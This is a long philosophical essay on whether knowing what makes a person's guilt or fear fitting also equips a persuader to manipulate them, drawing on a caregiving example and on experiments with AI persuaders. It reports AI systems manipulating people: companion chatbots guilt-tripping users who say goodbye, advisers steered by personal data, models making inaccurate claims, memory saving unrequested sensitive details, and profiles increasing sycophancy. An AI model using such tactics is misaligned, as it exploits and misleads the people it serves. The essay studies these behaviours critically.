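The guarantee depends on how the person reasons. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes it as holding for people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility. When there are more than two possible states, the only other continuous way of revising beliefs that preserves the guarantee is to hold one belief whatever the evidence. A seller who misreads what he learns about Maya might do worse than if he had learned nothing.

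The theorem doesn't establish premise 3 even for a seller who reasons perfectly, because information that never lowers his best result may not raise it either. A seller can also exploit some people without knowing anything about them, by trying a guilt trip on everyone he meets. So premise 3 is interesting only if it means that the knowledge needed to judge fit makes exploitation work better.

### A numerical example

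Suppose an adviser scores +1 for each appeal to guilt that fits, −1 for each appeal to guilt that doesn't, and 0 for each client whose guilt she leaves alone. Guilt fits 30% of her clients. If she can't tell which ones, appealing to everyone's guilt would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per client, so she does best to leave guilt alone and score 0. If she learns which clients guilt fits, she can appeal only to them and average 0.3 per client.

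A seller meets the same clients but cares only about making sales. An appeal to guilt succeeds with 80% of susceptible clients and 10% of the others, while plain reasons succeed with 30% of both. If 30% of clients are susceptible and the seller knows nothing about individual clients, appealing to guilt makes an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 sales per client. Plain reasons would average 0.30, so he uses guilt on everyone.

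Now suppose the seller, like the adviser, learns which clients guilt fits. If the susceptible clients are exactly those whom guilt fits, he will use guilt on them and plain reasons on everyone else. His success rate rises to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. But if susceptibility is independent of fit, 30% of the clients whom guilt fits are susceptible, and so are 30% of the rest. The success rate in both groups is still 0.31 for guilt and 0.30 for plain reasons, so the seller goes on as before and gains nothing. The adviser's score rises from 0 to 0.3 in both cases.

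Between and beyond these two cases, the seller's gain depends on how susceptibility and fit go together:

| Who is susceptible | Seller's success without the fact | Seller's success with the fact | What the seller does with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whom guilt fits, and nobody else | 0.31 | 0.45 | Uses guilt only where it fits |
| Half of those whom guilt fits, and 21% of the rest | 0.31 | 0.345 | Uses guilt only where it fits |
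| 30% of those whom guilt fits, and 30% of the rest | 0.31 | 0.31 | Uses guilt on everyone, as before |
| Nobody whom guilt fits, and 43% of the rest | 0.31 | 0.37 | Uses guilt only where it doesn't fit |

The last row shows that the seller can profit even when the people who deserve to feel guilty are the hardest to move. He leaves them alone and aims his guilt trips at the innocent. Knowing whom guilt fits helps him unless fit predicts susceptibility too weakly to change what he does.

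It isn't obvious which row is closest to real life. People can check an accusation against their own memories, so a reminder of a real promise should usually work better than an invented one. This would make people whom guilt fits more susceptible than others. But scrupulous people may blame themselves more than most despite doing less wrong, and people who regularly let others down may have learned not to mind.

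The seller would gain more from learning who is susceptible, which would raise his success to 0.45 in every row of the table. When susceptibility is independent of fit, the same information would not help the adviser, because guilt would still fit only 30% of the susceptible clients and she would still do best to leave it alone. So a fact can help either one without helping the other.

### Warrant and trigger

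The example separates two uses of a fact about a person. A fact bears on the *warrant* for an emotion if it helps to settle whether the emotion fits, or how strong it should be. A fact is a *trigger* if it helps to predict what will arouse the emotion or how far the emotion will move her. If every fact about Maya had only one of these uses, an adviser could learn the facts about warrant and avoid the triggers, and premise 3 would be false. But several facts have both:

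| Fact about Maya | Bearing on warrant | Use as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| She promised to keep her father at home | Guilt may fit if she breaks the promise | A reminder is likely to make her feel guilty |
| Her mother released her from the promise, if she did | Guilt about breaking it would not fit | Little, unless Maya does not know |
| She has cared for him for six years | Less guilt fits | A persuader can tell her not to give up after coming so far |
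| Nobody in the family can help, if that is so | Some of her fears are better founded | She has nobody to ask for a second opinion |
| She blames herself easily | None on how much guilt she deserves | A slight reminder will hurt her a great deal |
| She is easiest to sway late at night | None | It shows when to press her |

Her tiredness at night is the clearest case of a pure trigger. An adviser could judge how much guilt she deserves without knowing about the tiredness, and someone could exploit it without knowing about the promise. A considerate adviser might still want to know when she is tired, so they can bring up hard subjects in the morning.

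The promise can be used both to judge whether guilt fits and to manipulate. The same is often true of other facts that decide whether guilt fits, because they usually concern things the person did and remembers. Facts about the world can make fear fit without revealing what moves a person. For example, an adviser who learns that a care home has a bad record learns nothing about what moves Maya. Facts about what she stands to lose are more sensitive, because someone who knows that she could not bear to lose the family house can judge whether a warning about the house is appropriate and also knows what to threaten.

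Maya's habit of blaming herself is harder to classify. It is a trigger, but a careful adviser also needs to know about it to predict how much guilt a remark will cause, and a seller needs to make the same prediction. The adviser could instead mention the promise once, gently, and watch how Maya takes it, but her reaction would show how susceptible she is. Like Plato's doctor, an adviser who learns how to cause the right amount of guilt also learns how much would be too much and how to cause it.

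Premise 3 is therefore strongest where the intensity of the emotion matters. An adviser who knows how much guilt Maya deserves to feel, and how much each possible remark would make her feel, needs no further information to make her feel too guilty.

### Fitting emotions attached to the wrong choice

A manipulator can also misuse an emotion without making it too strong. The seller in the first row of the table uses guilt only on people whom it fits, yet something may still be wrong with what he does. Noggle's case of Jack and Jill shows what that could be.

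Jack brings up the possible lay-offs at Jill's work so that she will give in about the holidays. He doesn't need to tell her anything false or make her more anxious than her prospects warrant. He gets her to focus on her job while she makes a decision that has nothing to do with it. Noggle explains why this works by drawing on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who holds that an emotion limits the information a person takes into account and the options she seriously considers. While Jill is thinking about losing her job, she has less attention for the case against Jack's plan.

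Jack has to know about the possible lay-off, the same fact someone would need to judge whether Jill's anxiety fits. He must also expect that a reminder will make her anxious and that she will give way more easily when she is. He may know this from living with her, but he could also guess it, because most people worry about losing their jobs and many argue less well when they are worried. A fact that bears on whether an emotion fits can therefore be enough to exploit someone when the persuader combines it with common knowledge about people.

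This counts as exploitation in the sense premise 3 requires, because the pressure works whether or not the emotion fits. If the rumor of lay-offs were false but Jill believed it, Jack's reminder would work just as well.

Someone could treat Maya in the same way. Suppose she has chosen a care home, and a manager there wants her to pay for its most expensive room. The manager knows about the promise and mentions it whenever Maya hesitates over the price. A little guilt about the promise may fit, and the manager doesn't need to make her feel more than that. But she promised to keep her father at home, and a room with a better view doesn't fulfill that promise. If the room would make him much more comfortable, that is a reason to consider it, and the manager could say so without mentioning the promise.

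An adviser who wanted to help Maya think about what she still owes her mother would need to know about the same promise. Noggle gives a simpler example from the Bible. Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both things are true, and a friend who wanted to look after him would also need to know that he was hungry.

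Some knowledge is much harder to use against a person. Suppose that all an adviser knows about Maya's past is that her mother released her from the promise, and that Maya remembers this. The adviser can tell that guilt about breaking the promise would not fit, but knows of nothing in her past to reproach her with. Reminding her of the release would comfort her. The adviser could still try to frighten her about her father, but knowing about the release would not help with that. If Maya did not know about the release, perhaps because her mother had told only the adviser, the adviser could exploit her by not telling her.

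So Premise 3 is false as a claim about any knowledge that is enough for judging fit. A persuader often can't exploit the knowledge that a person is blameless, and can do little with the knowledge that she deserves blame if she doesn't care. But Maya does care, so an adviser who learns that breaking the promise would wrong her mother knows something that will trouble Maya whenever anyone brings it up, whatever the topic. If the adviser also finds out how hard she would take a reminder, so as not to hurt her too much, the adviser will know almost everything the care-home manager would want to know.

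## What experiments show about personal knowledge and persuasion

A care-home manager who knows about Maya's promise can use it to sell her a more expensive room, but she might have bought the room anyway. If he would have done almost as well knowing nothing about her, premise 3 would be true only in a trivial sense. Researchers have measured what personal knowledge adds by giving some persuaders facts about the people they talk to and withholding those facts from other persuaders. Many recent experiments use AI systems as the persuaders because researchers can control exactly what information a system has and have it talk to hundreds of people. Researchers use the term "personalisation" for adapting what one says, or how one says it, to what one knows about the recipient.

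### Ranking stocks with an AI adviser

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but the researchers hid their names. Participants saw market figures for each company, an argument for buying its stock and an argument against. They then discussed the companies with an AI adviser running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked them again.

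The adviser argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation regardless of what the participant thought. They told the adviser to present the ranking as its own judgment. With every participant, the adviser announced its ranking, defended its first choice, compared the companies in pairs, then went over the criteria again and summed up. It could use only figures and arguments that the participant could also see.

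For half the participants, the adviser tied these arguments to their circumstances and values. In every reply, it was instructed to connect a concrete fact about the person's life, such as their work, their age or whether they lived alone, to a point about a stock. Separately, for half the participants, the adviser matched its manner to their personality, for example by being talkative and enthusiastic with extraverts. Sixty people received both kinds of personalisation and sixty received neither.

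Among people who heard arguments about their own lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The first group was also more likely to move towards the adviser's ranking, with about twice the odds of a larger move. Matching personality had a weaker effect, as 53.3% of people changed their ranking with it and 40.8% without it. That difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

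Rahman and colleagues could not detect any effect of the personal arguments on what people thought of the adviser. Participants who heard them rated it about as correct, intelligent, trustworthy and likeable as the others did. They noticed that it was using facts about them, and they said it had influenced them more (an average of 5.20 out of 7, versus 4.46). So an adviser can move people further without seeming any better or worse to them. If Maya's friends asked whether she trusted her adviser, they would learn little about how far the adviser had swayed her.

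The personal arguments may have tipped some close decisions without changing how attractive people found each stock as much as the headline figures suggest. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. During the conversation, their ratings moved in favor of the adviser's first choice over its last by an average of 27.6 points when the adviser used facts about their lives and 27.4 points when it did not.

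Even in the group without personalisation, the adviser had each participant's first ranking and their reasons for it. The experiment therefore compares an adviser with a fair amount of information about a person's thinking to one that also has information about their life.

### Influence without a wrong answer

The researchers deliberately chose a task in which every ranking was defensible, so people who changed their minds were not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment therefore measures influence, not manipulation. To measure manipulation, the researchers would have needed a standard for when a participant's beliefs, emotions or choices had gone wrong.

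Some of the personal facts could have been good reasons to prefer one stock over another. An investor near retirement has less time to wait for a company to grow, and one with a small income is less able to afford a loss. But comparing a drug company to the participant's job may only make the company seem familiar. The adviser used personal facts in both ways in the same conversations, so we can't tell from the results which use changed people's rankings.

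However, the adviser had its ranking before the conversation began, so it was not using the facts to find out which stock suited the person. It would have used the same age and income to argue for the opposite ranking if the researchers had assigned it that. On Klenk's account, a human adviser who did this might be at fault for being indifferent to people's reasons. But the 59.2% figure does not measure indifference, and some of those people may have ended up with a ranking that suited them better.

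The experiment also suggests that some people are easier to influence than others, whatever the adviser knows about their lives. Participants who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors reported being more influenced by the adviser than those who called themselves advanced or expert. They also tended to move further towards its ranking, although that difference was not reliable after correction. Personal arguments did not work reliably better on them than on the experts. A dishonest seller might therefore gain from learning which customers are beginners.

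### Debates and political arguments

An earlier experiment seemed to give clearer evidence that personal data makes an AI system more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

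The researchers compared each kind of opponent with human debaters who had no personal data. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate were 81.2% higher. When GPT-4 had no data, they were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

These figures compare GPT-4 with people, but premise 3 depends on the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. Their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the P value to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Their best estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%, so the data may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the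 odds.

Human debaters did not become detectably more persuasive when given the same data, possibly because they had only a few minutes to think about how to use it. A speaker can know facts about a person and still not work out what to say to her, as the modest reading of Aristotle implies.

Larger experiments on politics have found that personal data adds little. According to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages in 2024 that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) had tailored to their readers, and found no benefit from personalisation. But the readers could not reply, and *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised the possibility that personalisation would help more in a conversation.

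Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether personal information makes language models more persuasive, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model saw the participant's opening opinion and their written explanation of it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. One trained the model itself on this information, and the other used it to train a second model that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

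On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people's opinions. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

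Results outside politics are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than other messages did. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worst, so a seller who misjudges Maya might do better with a generic message.

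Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) reviewed 53 experiments in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* A summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation, says that personalised advertisements were more persuasive on average because people found them more relevant. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments on AI persuasion and found insufficient evidence that language models are more or less persuasive than humans overall. That comparison doesn't show how much knowing the person helps either of them persuade.

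### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably the subject. Few people have firm opinions about a drug company whose name they don't know, but many have spent years forming their political opinions. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over human opponents was no longer statistically reliable on the topics that people felt most strongly about. (Each group of topics involved only a third of the debates, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.)

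The kind of personal data matters too. Someone's age and income affect which investments suit her, but they usually have much less bearing on whether a national policy is right. A political persuader who knows a voter's age mostly has to guess which arguments will appeal to her. Maya's choice is more like the investment decision, because she has to consider what she promised and what she can afford. The stock experiment may therefore be a better guide to her case than the political ones, even though its participants invested no money.

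Knowing a person's personality seems to be less useful to a persuader, at least when the persuader only imitates it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 British adults discussed a controversial topic with an AI system that behaved like either an extravert or an introvert. The two versions changed people's opinions equally, and matching the participant's own personality made no detectable difference. Similarly, a matching manner had no reliable effect in the stock experiment. Matz and colleagues did get positive results, but they tested messages written for people with a given psychological profile, which is different from talking the way those people talk.

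The experiments also differed in how freely persuaders could introduce evidence. Rahman and colleagues kept the evidence the same for everyone, so an adviser with personal data could gain an advantage only by framing that evidence differently. Hackenburg and colleagues let the models introduce new claims, and models tended to be more persuasive when they made more of them. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.30 more points of opinion change. If a persuader can tell people many things they have not heard before, personal framing may add little.

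In Maya's case, this probably makes personal knowledge more useful for appeals to guilt than for appeals to fear. An adviser who wants to frighten her about falls can cite plenty of medical evidence. There is much less new evidence about whether she should keep her word to her mother, so someone who wanted to persuade her on that point would have to rely more on what she already knows and how she sees it.

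Some researchers ask people how persuasive a message seems, while others check whether people change their minds, and these measures can give different results. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, participants found an AI system more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed with them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, without consistently changing what they gave to charity. Finding that personalised messages seem persuasive is therefore weak evidence that a manipulator could use personal data to change what Maya does.

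Even the choice between two measures of behavior can affect the result. The stock experiment found a large effect on rankings but none on the 0-to-100 ratings, which are closer to the scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used. The stock experiment had only 240 participants, too few to detect an effect as small as half a point. So the two sets of results contradict each other less than they appear to when 59.2% against 35.0% is compared with 0.43 points.

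### Manipulation by a stranger

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, show how little a persuader needs to know about someone to manipulate them. Researchers had another AI system chat briefly with each of six companion apps and then say goodbye. They used new accounts or fresh conversations so that the apps could not draw on memories of a user, and they collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, or 1,200 in total.

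In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, or implied that they would suffer if she left. Others hinted that they had something more to tell her, or described physically stopping her from going. The sixth app, designed for mental health and wellness, produced no such replies, so these tactics are avoidable in companion chatbots.

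The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When Jessie simply wished them well, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed another 98 seconds. When Jessie claimed to exist only for them and begged them not to leave, they sent an average of 0.93 messages.

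Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of one more thing worked. The appeal to guilt also kept people talking, but the guilt they reported did not explain why. Some people sent extra messages because they were angry and answered back, and many others were just being polite. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing after one of these manipulative replies said again that they wanted to leave.

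The researchers had doubted that guilt would play much of a role, because people usually feel it in close relationships, not towards someone they have just met. A stranger can make Maya curious or irritated and take advantage of her good manners, but would probably struggle to make her feel guilty about her father without knowing something about her. Personal knowledge may therefore matter more for exploiting guilt than the small average effects in the political experiments suggest.

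In another experiment, appealing to curiosity by hinting at one more thing worked about as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. People who read the exchange thought the hint was more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, intention to leave the app averaged 70 after reading the guilt-inducing reply, compared with 46 after the plain goodbye. A company that cared only about keeping its users would therefore have good reason to prefer the appeal to curiosity.

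A chatbot can also exploit a bad mood without knowing what caused it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Genç and colleagues in which pessimistic chatbots asked people to give to charity. The chatbots lowered people's mood, and people in a lower mood gave more, possibly to make themselves feel better. The chatbots' personality didn't reliably change donations overall, but where it increased them, it did so by making people feel worse, whether or not the cause warranted sadness.

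A persuader also doesn't need personal data to mislead people about the facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, since another model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. But they could still leave people with false beliefs. Similarly, an adviser who knew nothing about Maya could frighten her with an invented statistic about falls.

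So a persuader can do harm without personal knowledge. An adviser who knows nothing about Maya's past can still exploit her curiosity or politeness, or frighten her with false claims. The adviser's ignorance protects her only from manipulation that depends on knowing about her. It could protect her a great deal from being made to feel guilty about a promise, but it does little against a trick that works on nearly everyone.

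### Judging fit and exploiting people with the same facts

None of these experiments tested whether personal knowledge helps a persuader judge whether an emotion fits as much as it helps them exploit someone. They measured how far people moved or how long they stayed, not whether the persuader could tell which emotions would fit. In the debates and the stock experiment, the researchers chose which side the AI system would argue for before giving it any information about the participant, so it could not use the personal data to reach a better judgment.

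The results also leave unclear how persuaders used their knowledge. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on AI persuasion did not track how often models used manipulative cues, or whether those cues were associated with changes in belief or behavior. If personal data makes an adviser more persuasive, that may be because the adviser presses people harder or because it shows them reasons that apply to them. Only the first explanation would support premise 3.

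The personal data in these experiments also differed from what Maya's adviser would need to know. The persuaders mostly had demographic facts, values, personality scores and people's explanations of their own opinions. None of them had details like a promise a participant had made to her dying mother, or the time of night she was easiest to sway. Most of the conversations lasted only a few minutes, and the persuaders had far less to work with than a cousin who has known Maya all her life.

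To test premise 3 directly, researchers could give three groups of advisers different facts about the same people. The first group would learn only facts that bear on whether guilt fits, such as whether a promise was still binding. The second would learn only what makes a person easy to sway, and the third would learn nothing. Each adviser would judge how much guilt fitted the person, and the researchers would compare that judgment with one from people who knew the whole history. The adviser would then try to push the person towards a choice that was bad for her. Premise 3 would look strong if the first group's facts helped with both tasks, and weak if they greatly improved the judgments but hardly helped with the pushing.

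Such an experiment would be difficult to run. Participants who only imagined making a promise might feel little guilt about breaking it, and it would be wrong to use someone's real promise to her mother to push her into a bad decision. Researchers could use smaller obligations, such as an agreement between two participants to share a task, and let people reverse any decision afterwards. They would learn something about ordinary guilt but still have to guess how far the result applied to Maya.

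## How persistent memory and user profiles sharpen the dilemma

Unlike the persuaders in these experiments, an assistant with persistent memory can talk to one person for years and keep much of what that person says. Suppose Maya has used the same chatbot for a long time and has connected it to her email. She has asked it about her father's medicines, her overdraft and her insomnia, and it helped her write a speech for the anniversary of her mother's death. When she asks it about the care home, it may have as much information about her as a cousin would, and it may still have her exact words.

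### How an assistant remembers

The language model inside a chatbot usually stays the same however long someone talks to it. For the chatbot to remember her, other software has to save text about her and put that text in front of the model later. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, proposed a research design that separates the stages of this process, and ChatGPT's memory works along broadly similar lines. With Maya, the process might go like this:

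1. Maya asks the assistant to remember that her father is allergic to penicillin, and the software saves a note.
2. While she is working on the speech, she mentions the promise. She doesn't ask the assistant to save this, but the software saves it anyway, because it might be useful later.
3. After the conversation ends, a background process compares it with earlier ones and condenses them into a user profile. In Piskala's design, the profile covers lasting facts about the person, her present goals and emotional tone, her habits, and what she will probably need next.
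4. Weeks later, Maya asks about care homes. The software picks out the parts of the profile that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads, with an instruction to adapt the reply to her.

The software can make mistakes when it summarizes what Maya has said, and she sees only its reply. In one of Piskala's examples, an engineer keeps skipping the introductions to the assistant's answers. The software could infer that she likes directness, when she may just be short of time. Similarly, Maya's profile might describe her as feeling guilty about her father because of one bad evening.

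OpenAI increasingly relies on this kind of condensing. According to its *Dreaming*, memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, after strong cues such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that also draws on past chats. In June 2026, it began releasing a version that combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. OpenAI's own scores for factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

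According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late October 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Other assistants can use records that people didn't create for an assistant. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google's Gemini can use a person's web searches and that Meta's assistant uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram. A personal agent that answers email or pays bills needs access to the user's accounts, so it can also read what other people have written to the user. If Maya's mother once emailed Maya that she shouldn't feel bound by the promise, an assistant connected to the account might find the message years after Maya had forgotten it.

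### What ChatGPT saved about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about real people. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular users, most in Europe or the United States, used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them to research. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all.

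Dash and colleagues searched the user's messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" to find out who had prompted each memory entry. They found an explicit request behind only 84 entries. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. The true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower, because the search words they list are English and some participants used other languages.

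Dash and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the entries. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them. In 7% it found data that the law protects more strictly, most often about health. Thirty-five of the 65 people had at least one entry with such data, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless a user asked. These labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time. The 28% figure may also be too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include most notes attached to someone's account.

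Just over half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information, meaning a mental state such as a desire, intention, belief or emotion. GPT-4o was more reliable here, agreeing with the annotators 93% of the time. One sample entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. Among the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires and only 14% emotions.

An honest adviser and a manipulator can both use a recorded desire, just as both can use Maya's attachment to the family house. The entry about fear of failure is closer to a pure trigger. It doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular career move is risky, but a manipulator could use it to make this person anxious about one.

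Most entries were faithful to what people had written. When GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history, it rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. It found only weak support for 5% and none for 4%, though some of those entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In one weakly supported case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. That mistake is harmless, but the same kind of inference could lead an assistant to note, based on Maya's question about prices, that she wants her father out of the house.

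The 2,050 entries all come from the list of saved notes, so they don't show what the newer background process keeps. To estimate what a less selective system would collect, Dash and colleagues got other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on a much larger set of messages. The share of notes containing sensitive information rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share containing psychological information rose from 52% to 55–59%. The imitated notes also contained much information that ChatGPT's own notes lacked.

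### How memory helps in judging fit

A memory system can record the history that determines whether guilt fits. Maya's email might contain six years of hospital appointments and pharmacy receipts, and her chats might describe the many nights she got up to help her father. If she tells the assistant that she has never done enough for him, it can show her dated evidence that she kept her promise for six years. An adviser who had just met her would have only her own account, which is likely to be too harsh.

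Memory also helps an assistant judge how strong an appeal should be. If Maya was miserable for a week after the assistant last mentioned the promise, the assistant can raise the subject more gently or leave it alone. An assistant with no memory of that week might have to hurt her again to learn how strongly she reacts.

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) give the example of a financial assistant that reminds a user that she regretted her impulsive purchases last January and asks whether she wants to return to a budgeting rule. They expect a moderate amount of memory to make people better off, partly by helping them keep track of their commitments, but too much to make them feel watched.

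But the record is one-sided. People often turn to a chatbot when something has gone wrong, so Maya's chats may describe most of the bad nights and few of the ordinary ones. They also leave out her mother's side. More generally, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a history of conversations doesn't show how the user interpreted them or what advice she got elsewhere. If Maya's mother released her from the promise and Maya never mentioned it in a chat, the assistant could have every message Maya ever sent and still treat the promise as binding.

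### How memory helps in exploiting someone

Dorri and Zwick are mainly interested in the power that memory gives. They define "memory power asymmetry" as an imbalance in which one party to a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history far better than the other, and so can use it selectively. They argue that people have always relied on each other to forget, because forgetting makes it easier to forgive and to change. A chatbot's records need not fade as human memory does. Their paper is conceptual, so they argue for their claims about how this imbalance affects people but do not measure the effects.

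Memory can join facts that a person disclosed separately. Maya mentioned her insomnia when she asked about sleeping pills, her overdraft when she asked for help with a budget, and the promise when she was writing the speech. Each remark reveals little by itself, but together they show that she is short of sleep and money and feels bound to her mother, which is roughly what a dishonest care-home manager would want to know. Li and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that this is more likely when one assistant serves many purposes, because an inference from one part of a person's life can then influence advice about another. Dash and colleagues measured what ChatGPT saves, but not whether combining the entries makes it easier to influence people.

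Memory can also reveal what moved someone before, and when. Suppose the records show that the assistant has mentioned the promise to Maya 20 times during the day, and that she changed her plans after 4 of those reminders. After midnight, it mentioned the promise 10 times, and she changed her plans after 7. Maya never told anyone that she is easiest to sway late at night, and she may not know it, but anyone who compared the two rates would suspect it. (They could be wrong, since Maya may talk about the promise at night only when she is already wavering.)

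Dorri and Zwick call this growing record of a person's weak points "vulnerability accumulation". It is the strongest reason to think the experiments on personal data understate premise 3, because the persuaders in those experiments had no record of which appeals had worked on a person before. We don't yet know whether such a record would make a persuader much more effective.

A persuader with a long record can also choose which episode to bring up, and when. Suppose Maya once told the assistant that a promise to the dying is sacred, and on another night that her mother would have hated to see her so exhausted. Just before she phones the care home, the assistant could remind her of either remark. Both reminders would be accurate, so she couldn't accuse it of lying. But if it mentioned only the first, it would give her a reason to feel guilty and withhold a reason not to. Her guilt might then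 be justified by what she had in mind without fitting her actual situation. Dorri and Zwick think selective reminders become manipulative when they exploit a person's vulnerabilities or steadily steer her towards the company's aims at her expense.

Finally, the assistant can keep a record of what Maya has forgotten. She may have promised to keep her father at home "as long as I can", and years later have forgotten that condition. An assistant that still had her original wording could relieve much of her guilt. One that summarized it as a promise to keep him at home would make her guilt worse, and Maya might trust the summary over her own memory. Dorri and Zwick warn that whoever holds the archive can come to control the story of what happened, and that in extreme cases a distorted account could make people doubt what they remember.

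Guilt doesn't stop fitting just because someone has forgotten what they did. If Maya once wronged her mother, never made amends and has since forgotten, a reminder might arouse guilt that fits. The reminder could still be cruel, and a human adviser would often have forgotten too, and so spared her.

### Profiles that make an assistant too agreeable

An assistant that knows more about Maya might still judge worse. One reason is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users too readily or mirror their views. Jain and colleagues tested whether knowing a user makes sycophancy worse. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a profile.

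Next, they asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had decided that the person asking *was* in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They compared replies that a model gave without any context to replies it gave after reading a student's conversations or profile. The table gives the changes in percentage points, as the researchers estimated them:

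| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with a student's conversations | Change with a student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Each of these questions is in effect a request for a verdict on fit, meaning a bare answer about whether an emotion fits. If the forum was right, at least a little guilt was warranted, but the sycophantic replies told people it wasn't. Adding a user profile made three of the five models considerably more likely to make this mistake.

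The models do not seem to have agreed more because they understood the students better. In the two models the researchers checked, how accurately the model had inferred a student's personality made no detectable difference to agreement. Three models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that contained nothing about the student. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information in them.

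The researchers built the profiles themselves, so a commercial memory system might do better or worse. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. GPT 5.1 shows that a profile need not make a model more agreeable. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says there are many ways to personalise a model without making it more agreeable.

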